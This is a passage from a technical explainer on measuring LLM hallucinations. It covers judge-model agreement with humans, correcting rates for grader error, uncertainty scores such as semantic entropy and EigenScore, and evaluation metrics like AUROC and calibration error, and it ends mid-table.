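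Checking longer text against a source is harder. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with two annotators on 150 examples and found kappas of 0.80 and 0.86. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.79, so the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was similar whether it graded its own answers or another model's, which is some evidence that it doesn't favour its own. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), judges checked summaries one sentence at a time. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

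Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, when two models both contradicted a dataset's label, adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other.

A judge can also have high overall agreement with human labels while missing nearly everything it is supposed to catch. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different task, in which people approved 122 of 130 items and rejected 8. GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of the items but caught only one of the eight they rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96% and caught six. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore ask for its sensitivity and specificity separately, and for the number of hallucinated answers used to calculate the sensitivity.

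The judge's prompt needs testing as well as the model. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names, then adjusted the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched their labels more closely. They then tested several current models as judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on those outputs and on 108 others they had held back. The held-back outputs matter because a prompt will look better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones.

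Some judges give a graded score instead of a verdict. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B score replies from 0 (no hallucination) to 100, and asked one expert to rescore 50 of them. The rank correlation between judge and expert was 0.60 for claims that the source didn't support and 0.79 for errors of interpretation or reasoning. Half the scores differed by four points or less, but the judge had given 80 or more to 41 of the 50 replies, which left little room for large differences. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would score ordinary replies, most of which should be near the bottom of the scale. The scores aren't probabilities, and Lee, Zhang and colleagues don't treat them as such.

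### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If someone has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to work back from the rate that the grader reports to the true rate. Its flags come from two places. It flags some of the hallucinated answers, in proportion to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags some of the sound ones, in proportion to 1 − specificity. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

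Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket then gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works only if the bracket is above zero, that is, if the grader is better than chance.

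If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's answers, the true hallucination rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are hallucinated. The grader flags 53 of these and wrongly flags 47 of the 933 sound answers, for a total of 100. If the specificity were 0.90, the true rate would be zero, because the grader would flag 10% of answers even if the model never hallucinated.

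The table gives the true rate for other combinations, keeping sensitivity at 0.80.

| Observed rate | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | below zero | below zero | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

An observed rate of 50% corresponds to roughly the same true rate whichever specificity is right, but an observed rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from zero to slightly more than 10%. When hallucinations are rare, nearly all the answers are sound, so even a small false-alarm rate produces a large share of the flags. The same grader therefore becomes less informative as models improve. An estimated true rate below zero usually means that the grader's specificity on these answers is higher than assumed, though it can also arise by chance.

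In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. People estimate them by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a sample, and this adds uncertainty that most published rates ignore. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for a confidence interval that includes it. (They count correct answers where this section counts hallucinated ones, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity here.) Leaving aside some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

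[p(1 − p)/n + t² × se(1 − se)/h + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/s] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n graded answers, and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity, se, is estimated from h hallucinated answers that people have labelled, and the specificity, sp, from s sound ones. When t is low, (1 − t)² is close to 1 and t² is close to 0, so uncertainty in the specificity has nearly its full effect on the corrected rate and uncertainty in the sensitivity has almost none.

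In the example above, suppose the grader labelled 1,000 answers and people checked it on 100 hallucinated and 100 sound ones. With the small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 12%. An ordinary margin of error, which treats the grader's labels as the truth, would give 8% to 12% and exclude the corrected estimate of 6.7%. Checking the grader on 400 sound answers instead of 100 narrows the adjusted interval to between 3% and 10%, but checking it on 400 hallucinated answers instead of 100 makes almost no difference.

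Sometimes the grader isn't worth using. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the model and found about 6.7% hallucinated, the interval would also be roughly 3% to 10%, with no more human labels than the original check and no grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected grader works better than using the same human effort to label answers directly. A grader that makes both kinds of mistake equally often has to be right more than about 85% of the time, and it helps most when around half the answers are bad. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

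The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the checked ones. The share of hallucinated answers can differ between the two sets, but their difficulty can't differ much. For instance, correcting with FaithJudge's specificity of 87% would turn any observed rate below 13% into zero or less. But that figure comes from summaries chosen to be hard, and FaithJudge probably raises fewer false alarms on easy ones.

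### When the grader treats models differently

If a grader makes mistakes at the same rates on two models' answers, its errors shrink the gap between them but don't, on average, change which one looks better. If the rates differ, the order can reverse. Suppose model A hallucinates in 8% of its answers and model B in 6%, and the grader catches 80% of hallucinations from either. But model B paraphrases more freely, so the grader wrongly flags 8% of its sound answers and only 3% of model A's. The measured hallucination rates are then 9.2% for A and 12.3% for B, so B looks worse even though it hallucinates less.

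Correcting both observed rates with the same average sensitivity and specificity leaves them in the wrong order and widens the gap between them, here from 3.2 percentage points to 4.2, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides both by the same number below 1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, entirely in the wrong direction. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where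 a coin toss gives 1.

Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removes the false assumption, but it needs twice as many human labels and still couldn't show which model was ahead. Its estimate of the gap was near zero, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from each model's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma 15 points ahead, which was the right direction but about three times the true gap. The judges in this test were unusually weak on biology, but their raw verdicts also gave the wrong gap in mathematics, where they were better. The two models were practically tied there, but Mistral Large put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

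Separate measurements of the judge's errors can work well when the judge is adequate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimated these errors using a tenth of the human votes on each of six Chatbot Arena models. The correction reduced the average bias for all six, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish models that perform similarly.

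Fiedler recommends reporting whether a rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels it is based on, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. A comparison should give these figures for each model and show how far they differ. If the grader's sensitivity or specificity clearly differs between models, a shared correction isn't defensible. If the grader is poor on either model, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable result.

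## Computing a score for a single answer

The graders described so far compare an answer with a reference answer or a source text. A new question from a user often comes with neither, so most answer scores measure the model's own behaviour instead. Each method assumes some link between this behaviour and truth.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Token-probability scores combine the probabilities of the tokens picked. They need no further calls to the model and almost no extra computation.

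Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain in *SelfCheckGPT* why this might work. They assume that a model gives low probabilities to words when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Lionel Messi probably appears many times in the model's training data, so it should give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". The name "John Smith" doesn't identify a particular person, so after "John Smith is a" the model spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it produces is likely to be wrong.

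The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Most scores therefore average the logarithms:

mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. The result is zero or negative, and values near zero indicate confidence. Two other common scores express the same quantity on different scales:

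geometric mean probability = exp(mean log-probability)

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

The geometric mean ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Writers use "perplexity" loosely. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the negative mean log-probability, without taking the exponential. *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), an announcement from the company Cleanlab, uses it for the mean log-probability itself. All these versions rank answers identically once the signs are adjusted so that a higher score means the same thing in each, but a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the others.

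Averaging can hide doubt about the part of an answer that matters. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens about *Pride and Prejudice*, giving 19 of them a probability of 0.99 and the year Austen finished the manuscript a probability of 0.30. The mean log-probability is −0.07, the geometric mean 0.93 and the perplexity 1.07, so the answer looks safe even though the date is doubtful. Some scores instead use the lowest token probability, here 0.30. This catches the doubtful date, but an unusual, harmless word would lower the score just as much. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that averaging over length has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

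These numbers measure how likely the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be true. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one correct answer between them, so each can get a modest score even when the model puts nearly all its probability on Paris. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far raw scores are from real probabilities. For a small Qwen model answering trivia questions, perplexity-based confidence differed from observed accuracy by 63 percentage points on average. Passing the scores through a separate mapping cut the difference to 6 points and hardly changed how well they ranked the answers.

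### Asking the model

The most direct approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence in the answer, for instance from 1 to 5. This takes one further call and works with any model that returns text. Researchers call the rating verbalised confidence. Goh and Mueller (2026) credit a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues with showing that it detects errors surprisingly well (*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*).

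Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use a simpler scale. They show the model a question and a proposed answer and have it reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. They do this in a fresh conversation so that the model doesn't see the earlier exchange, and a different model can do the judging. But with only three values, the score can't rank answers that received the same reply. If the model calls 300 answers incorrect and a reviewer has time to read 50, the reviewer can't use the score to choose which 50.

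A stated confidence is also generated text, and answers given with "90%" confidence aren't necessarily right nine times in ten. The P(True) method instead derives confidence from token probabilities. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the software samples several answers to the question. It then lists them in a prompt, adds the answer to be scored, and asks the model whether that answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "a" as its next token. Because this is the probability of a verdict, it doesn't depend on how many ways the original answer could be worded.

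Farquhar and colleagues also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, so their version needs some labelled answers. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library with more than 30 scoring methods, classifies P(True) as needing no sampling. Two products that offer "P(True)" may therefore differ a good deal in how much computation they need.

All these methods assume that a model can detect a mistake by rechecking its answer. That is plausible for arithmetic, where checking the steps may reveal a slip, but less so for an isolated fact. A model that has learned the wrong birth year has nothing new to check it against.

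### Asking the question again

Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. They assume that a model will repeat what it has learned but vary what it makes up. They rely on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, while higher temperatures give less likely tokens a greater chance.

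SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the origins of this approach. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage at temperature 0, then 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. Their program compares each sentence of the first passage with all 20 samples and gives it a score, where a high number is the warning. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

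| Variant | How it compares a sentence with the samples |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1 |
| Question answering | writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer |
| n-gram | counts words or short phrases across all the passages and looks for rare ones in the sentence |
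| Entailment | uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence |
| Prompt | asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence |

The prompt variant did best in the paper's tests. For each sentence, it counts a "yes" (the sample supports the sentence) as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, then averages over the samples. If 14 samples support a sentence, 5 don't and the model gives no clear answer for one, the score is (5 + 0.5) / 20, or about 0.28. A passage's score is the average over its sentences.

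This takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so scoring a typical one required generating 20 more passages and running 160 yes-or-no checks. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment variant as a compromise that needs less computation. Fewer samples may also be enough. When they cut the prompt variant from 20 samples to 4, the correlation between its passage scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

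Samples can also differ because they cover different things. If a biography mentions the subject's school and most of the samples leave it out, the prompt variant will get mostly "no" answers and score a true detail as a likely hallucination. The entailment variant is less affected because it ignores the classifier's "neutral" option and compares only support and contradiction.

### Semantic entropy

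The other main origin is semantic entropy, in the form that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.
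3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, where p is the share of the answers in a cluster:

semantic entropy = −(sum over clusters of p × log p)

Suppose someone asks when Austen finished the manuscript, and seven answers say 1797, two say 1796 and one says 1811. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms are:

- 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250
- 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322
- 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230

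They add up to 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be log 10, or 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The method doesn't detect a mistake that a model learned in training and makes every time.

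The 0.80 is also a score for the whole question, so "1797" and "1811" both get it, even though the model answered 1797 seven times and 1811 once. Farquhar and colleagues draw a separate answer at a low temperature, treat it as the model's best attempt, and use the entropy to predict whether that answer is right. Someone scoring an answer that a user has already seen might prefer the share of samples that agree with it, which would be 70% for 1797 and 10% for 1811.

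The calculation above is the "discrete" version, which counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by its length-normalised probability, adds up the weights in each cluster, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly, and the discrete version works without token probabilities.

The score also depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. One test question asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers said 1998 and others 1 October 1998, so the program put them in different clusters and flagged a likely confabulation. The answers were consistent, and the full date was correct. Annotators have a similar difficulty deciding whether a less precise answer is good enough.

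Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies can differ in order and emphasis without contradicting each other. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions.

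### What sampling costs

Generating the ten extra answers usually takes most of the computation for semantic entropy. Sorting them by meaning takes between 18 entailment checks, if all ten mean the same, and 90, if they all differ, counting both directions. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which compares every answer with every other, reports that a small entailment classifier made the 380 comparisons for 20 answers in about 0.8 seconds.

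Sampling takes more compute with models that reason at length before answering, because each sample repeats the reasoning. *TrAC* (2026) proposes a score that takes less compute, since it needs one full reasoning trace and one short extra answer. In the paper's tests, this score had an average AUROC 0.016 higher than agreement among eight full samples, although agreement did slightly better on two sets of mathematics problems.

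The temperature needs choosing too. If it is very low, all ten answers will be identical and the entropy will be zero, even when the model is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their method especially sensitive to how they sampled, but others have found that temperature has a large effect. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-Turbo on trivia questions rose from 0.58 at temperature 0.3 to 0.73 at temperature 1.4. *Monte Carlo Temperature* also concludes that the choice of temperature strongly affects such scores, and that finding the best value for each case takes a lot of computation. A threshold chosen at one temperature probably won't work well at another.

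### Hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden-state scores are based on patterns in these numbers. They require access to the model's internals, which usually means running the model oneself.

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud and Zhejiang University, is a sampling method that compares hidden states instead of text. It samples ten answers and represents each by the hidden state of its last token, taken from a layer halfway through the model. From these ten lists it calculates a covariance matrix, a ten-by-ten table of how closely each pair of answers varies together. The matrix has ten eigenvalues, which measure how much variation there is along each of ten independent directions. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

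EigenScore = (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₁₀) / 10

Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to every eigenvalue because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If all ten answers are identical, one eigenvalue is large and the other nine equal 0.001, which has a logarithm of about −6.9, so the score is low. As the answers diverge, more eigenvalues rise above 0.001 and the score goes up, so a high EigenScore is a sign of possible hallucination.

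EigenScore needs no entailment classifier, and it doesn't have to decide whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" belong in the same cluster, because their hidden states can be close without being identical. But like semantic entropy, it relies on wrong answers varying between samples. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by trimming the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in the hidden states. They argue that these extreme values encourage overconfident answers, and that without them the model's answers should vary more when it lacks knowledge.

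Different programs calculate EigenScore differently. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses the last layer by default, instead of the middle one. It also averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and takes logarithms to base 10. A published threshold is therefore useful only with the program that produced it.

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score of the same name that can be computed from a single answer. The model processes the text once, and the hidden states from one layer form a matrix with a column for each token. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the hidden states extend along each of a set of independent directions. D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, where τ is chosen in advance. If the singular values are 100, 60, 30, 8 and 2 and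 τ is 5, the cutoff is 20 and the D-Score is 3. The detector flags a text when its D-Score exceeds a limit set using labelled examples.

A related method, LLM-Check, applies a calculation like EigenScore's to the tokens of a single answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025). LLM-Check averages logarithms, whereas D-Score counts directions.

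Raimondi and colleagues reason that the hidden states for a well-supported text should lie mostly along a few directions. If the text makes a claim that conflicts with information in the model, the hidden states may carry traces of both, which would add directions. They prove that the score must rise if the conflict adds directions that are strong enough and independent of the existing ones. They don't prove that false claims have this effect, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

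D-Score could in principle flag a mistake that the model makes every time, because it doesn't depend on answers varying, but the model must also contain information that contradicts the mistake. If the model has learned something false, there may be no conflict to detect. Long or varied texts can also score high without errors, since the score can be as large as the number of tokens. In the main tests by Raimondi and colleagues, on three fairly small and older models, AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they use the best-performing layer for each model.

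Another option is to train a classifier on hidden states from answers already labelled right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tried this for comparison and found it did worse when the questions came from a different dataset than the training examples.

### Combining several scores

Scores have to be on a common scale before anyone can average them. The library from Yaldiz and colleagues offers two main ways to rescale them. Min-max normalisation rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so an answer at 0.8 is near the top of the observed range but isn't necessarily 80% likely to be true. Isotonic regression uses labelled answers to convert each score into the accuracy observed among answers with similar scores, assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises.

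Bouchard and Chauhan, who work at the healthcare company CVS Health, combine scores in an open toolkit called uqlm. They convert every component to a trust score between 0 and 1. For semantic entropy, they divide by the largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. The example with clusters of 7, 2 and 1 becomes 1 − 0.80/2.30, or 0.65. The combined score is a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose an answer has a geometric mean token probability of 0.93, a converted semantic entropy of 0.65 and a self-judgment of 0.5, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its combined score is:

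0.2 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.66

The user supplies a set of graded answers, and the toolkit searches for the weights that give the best result on them, such as the highest AUROC. It can then choose a threshold, or tune the weights and threshold together. Errors in the grading carry over into the weights, and a new model or type of question probably requires new tuning. In the developers' own tests on Gemini 1.0 Pro, the combined score had the best or second-best AUROC on four of six question sets. The best single component varied between sets, which is the main argument for tuning.

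Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model is a commercial product that returns a trust score with each answer. According to Athalye and colleagues, it calls the underlying model several times to have it reflect on candidate answers, calculate probability measures and check whether the candidates agree in meaning. Their announcement doesn't give the weights used to combine these into a score, so outsiders can't reproduce it. In one of their examples, the system wrongly answers that 18 is opposite 4 on a dartboard (the correct number is 16) and gets a trust score of 0.379. In its own tests with GPT-4, Cleanlab reports AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.99 on five question sets, higher on each than token probability or self-evaluation.

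Goh and Mueller, also at Cleanlab, describe their newer method, CONSTRUCT, in more detail. It scores structured outputs, in which a model fills in named fields from a document, such as the date and total on an invoice. A "verifier" model, which can be any language model, receives the original instructions, the document and the completed fields. CONSTRUCT calls the verifier five times in parallel, using three kinds of prompt:

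- Some calls ask for one score for the whole output.
- Some ask for a score for each field.
- Some ask the verifier to list the doubtful fields and then score the whole output. CONSTRUCT gives the listed fields 0.1 and the others 0.9.

A field's trust score is the average of its scores from these calls. The score for the whole output needs more care, because one wrong field makes the output wrong. When a call scores the fields separately, CONSTRUCT combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the values is low:

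harmonic mean = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/S_n)

In Goh and Mueller's invoice example, the model gets the date and the total wrong, and the four fields receive trust scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. The scores average 0.54, but their harmonic mean is 0.10. CONSTRUCT averages such harmonic means with the scores that the verifier gives the whole output directly, and the final score here is 0.18.

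CONSTRUCT relies on the verifier to detect mistakes by comparing the fields with the document, so it measures mainly faithfulness. It doesn't have the original model fill in the form again. Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT detects errors with much higher precision and recall than existing techniques, including on outputs from GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but this too is a vendor's test of its own method.

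TRUST scores have a confusingly similar name but come from different work, *When can you TRUST Large Language Models?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The letters stand for "Temperature-Related Unambiguity via Similarity Tracking". The method samples several outputs and measures how similar they are in meaning, an idea close to SelfCheckGPT's. Its main addition is that it is meant to work on any system that takes in text and returns text, without access to internals or a restriction to one-token answers. Its developers, again assessing their own method, report that it strongly outperforms standard methods.

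### When a provider hides token probabilities

Goh and Mueller point out that Anthropic's models, and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, don't expose token probabilities. Without them, nobody can calculate perplexity, the lowest token probability, P(True) or the standard version of semantic entropy. Verbalised confidence, discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, CONSTRUCT and TRUST scores still work. A combination like uqlm can still use its remaining components, as Bouchard and Chauhan did for a version of GPT-3.5 that gave them no probabilities. Hidden-state scores need even more access. Yaldiz and colleagues, for example, report no EigenScore results for GPT-4o-mini, although they could calculate P(True) for it.

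Manakul and colleagues tried to get around the problem by running GPT-3's text through a different model, LLaMA, and using LLaMA's probabilities. The correlation between the average log-probability score and human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.22. They suggest that models phrase things differently, so a word that is common in one model's writing can have a low probability under another.

| Family | Access needed | Model calls beyond the answer | Assumption |
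|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, including perplexity | token probabilities | none | models give low probabilities to words when they lack knowledge |
| Verbalised confidence | text only | 1 | a model can recognise its own mistakes |
| P(True) | token probabilities | 1, plus any sampled answers | a model can recognise its own mistakes |
| SelfCheckGPT | text only | 20 samples in the original tests, plus comparisons | made-up details vary between samples |
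| Semantic entropy | text only for the discrete version, otherwise token probabilities | 10 samples, plus entailment checks | wrong answers vary in meaning |
| TRUST scores | text only | several samples | unreliable outputs vary in meaning |
| EigenScore | hidden states | 10 samples | wrong answers have more varied hidden states |
| D-Score | hidden states | 1 reading of the text | false claims conflict with information in the model |
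| uqlm combination | depends on the components | depends on the components | weights that suit the graded answers also suit new ones |
| Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model | access to a base model | several | the different signals make up for one another's failures |
| CONSTRUCT | text only | 5 | a verifier can spot mistakes by rereading the document |

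## Testing whether an answer score separates true from false

The assumptions behind these scores don't always hold, so researchers test the scores. They label a model's answers to a set of questions as true or false, then measure how well the score separates the two groups. They most often report AUROC.

### AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random true answer above a random false one. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the calculation doesn't need the curve. Suppose a test has three true answers with trust scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and three false ones with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Pairing each true answer with each false one gives nine pairs:

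| | False, 0.2 | False, 0.4 | False, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, 0.5 | in order | in order | out of order |
| True, 0.8 | in order | in order | in order |
| True, 0.9 | in order | in order | in order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

The share of answers classified correctly depends on the threshold someone picks, so the 89% doesn't measure it. If software showed every answer scoring 0.5 or more, it would show the three true answers and one false one and withhold the other two false ones, so five of its six decisions would be right.

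AUROC also ignores how common false answers are. With ten copies of each true answer, 80 of 90 pairs would be in order and the AUROC would still be 0.89. This makes AUROC useful for comparing tests with different error rates, but a person looking for the false answers would have ten times as many true answers to search through.

### PR-AUC

A reviewer looking for false answers could start with the lowest trust score and read upwards. Precision is the share of the answers read so far that are false, and recall is the share of all the false answers found so far. In the original six, the first, second and fourth answers the reviewer reads are false, so precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 when each is found. The average of those figures, 0.92, is the usual estimate of PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve.

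With ten copies of each true answer, the reviewer reads ten true answers that scored 0.5 before reaching the last false one. Precision at that point is 3/13, and PR-AUC drops to 0.74. Reading in random order would give an average PR-AUC of about 0.65 on the first test and 0.18 on this larger one. On a large test, random order gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of false answers, so a PR-AUC means little unless that share is stated with it. PR-AUC also depends on whether the reviewer is looking for false or true answers. A reviewer looking for true answers in the larger test, reading from the highest score down, would get 0.99.

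### Calibration error

AUROC and PR-AUC depend only on the order of the scores. If a product displays a trust score as a probability, the values matter too. To check the values, researchers group answers by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of answers in that group that are true. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

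The same six answers can be split into two bins, one for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest. The lower bin holds two answers with an average score of 0.3, and neither is true, so the gap is 0.3. The upper bin holds four with an average of 0.725, and three are true, so the gap is 0.025. The ECE is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025) / 6, or about 0.12.

Dividing every calibrated score by ten leaves the order unchanged but makes the scores too low as probabilities. A score that gives every answer 0.5 when half of them are true is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate true answers from false ones.

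| Score | AUROC | ECE, two bins |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| original divided by ten | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 |

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins when there are few answers. With ten bins, each of the six original answers would be in its own bin, and the ECE would be 0.35 instead of 0.12.

### Wrong labels

All three measures treat the labels as correct. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of labelling mistakes on AUROC depends on whether the mistakes are related to the score.

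If a grader mislabels answers at random, AUROC moves towards 0.5. When half the answers are true and the grader gets a fraction e of them wrong:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (real AUROC − 0.5)

With 10% of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.89 would be measured as about 0.81. Santilli and colleagues call AUROC unbiased in this case, which is true of the ranking of detectors but not of their scores. Every detector's margin above chance (0.5) shrinks by the same proportion, so on average the best detector still ranks first.

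The problem is more serious when the grader and the score share a bias. For example, a score based on the probability of a whole answer tends to be low for long answers. If the grader also tends to mark long answers wrong, AUROC will go up even if neither the score nor the grader's labels have much to do with truth. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores on four models and four question sets, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. They also had four people label each of 450 answers. Judge models matched the human labels best, and most of the commonly used word-overlap and similarity metrics matched them poorly.

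### The Illusion of Progress

Among these sources, *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest demonstration of the problem. The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 3,610 real Google queries from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. Each model wrote one answer per question at a low temperature for the detectors to assess, and ten more at temperature 1 for the methods that need samples.

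The six detectors were perplexity, semantic entropy, EigenScore, length-normalised entropy, LogDet and eRank. Length-normalised entropy averages token-level uncertainty over the samples, while LogDet and eRank measure how spread out the hidden states are. Janiak and colleagues labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L, counting any score below 0.3 as a hallucination, and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference.

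These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open when the models saw no example answers. The last row uses nothing but the length of the answer.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
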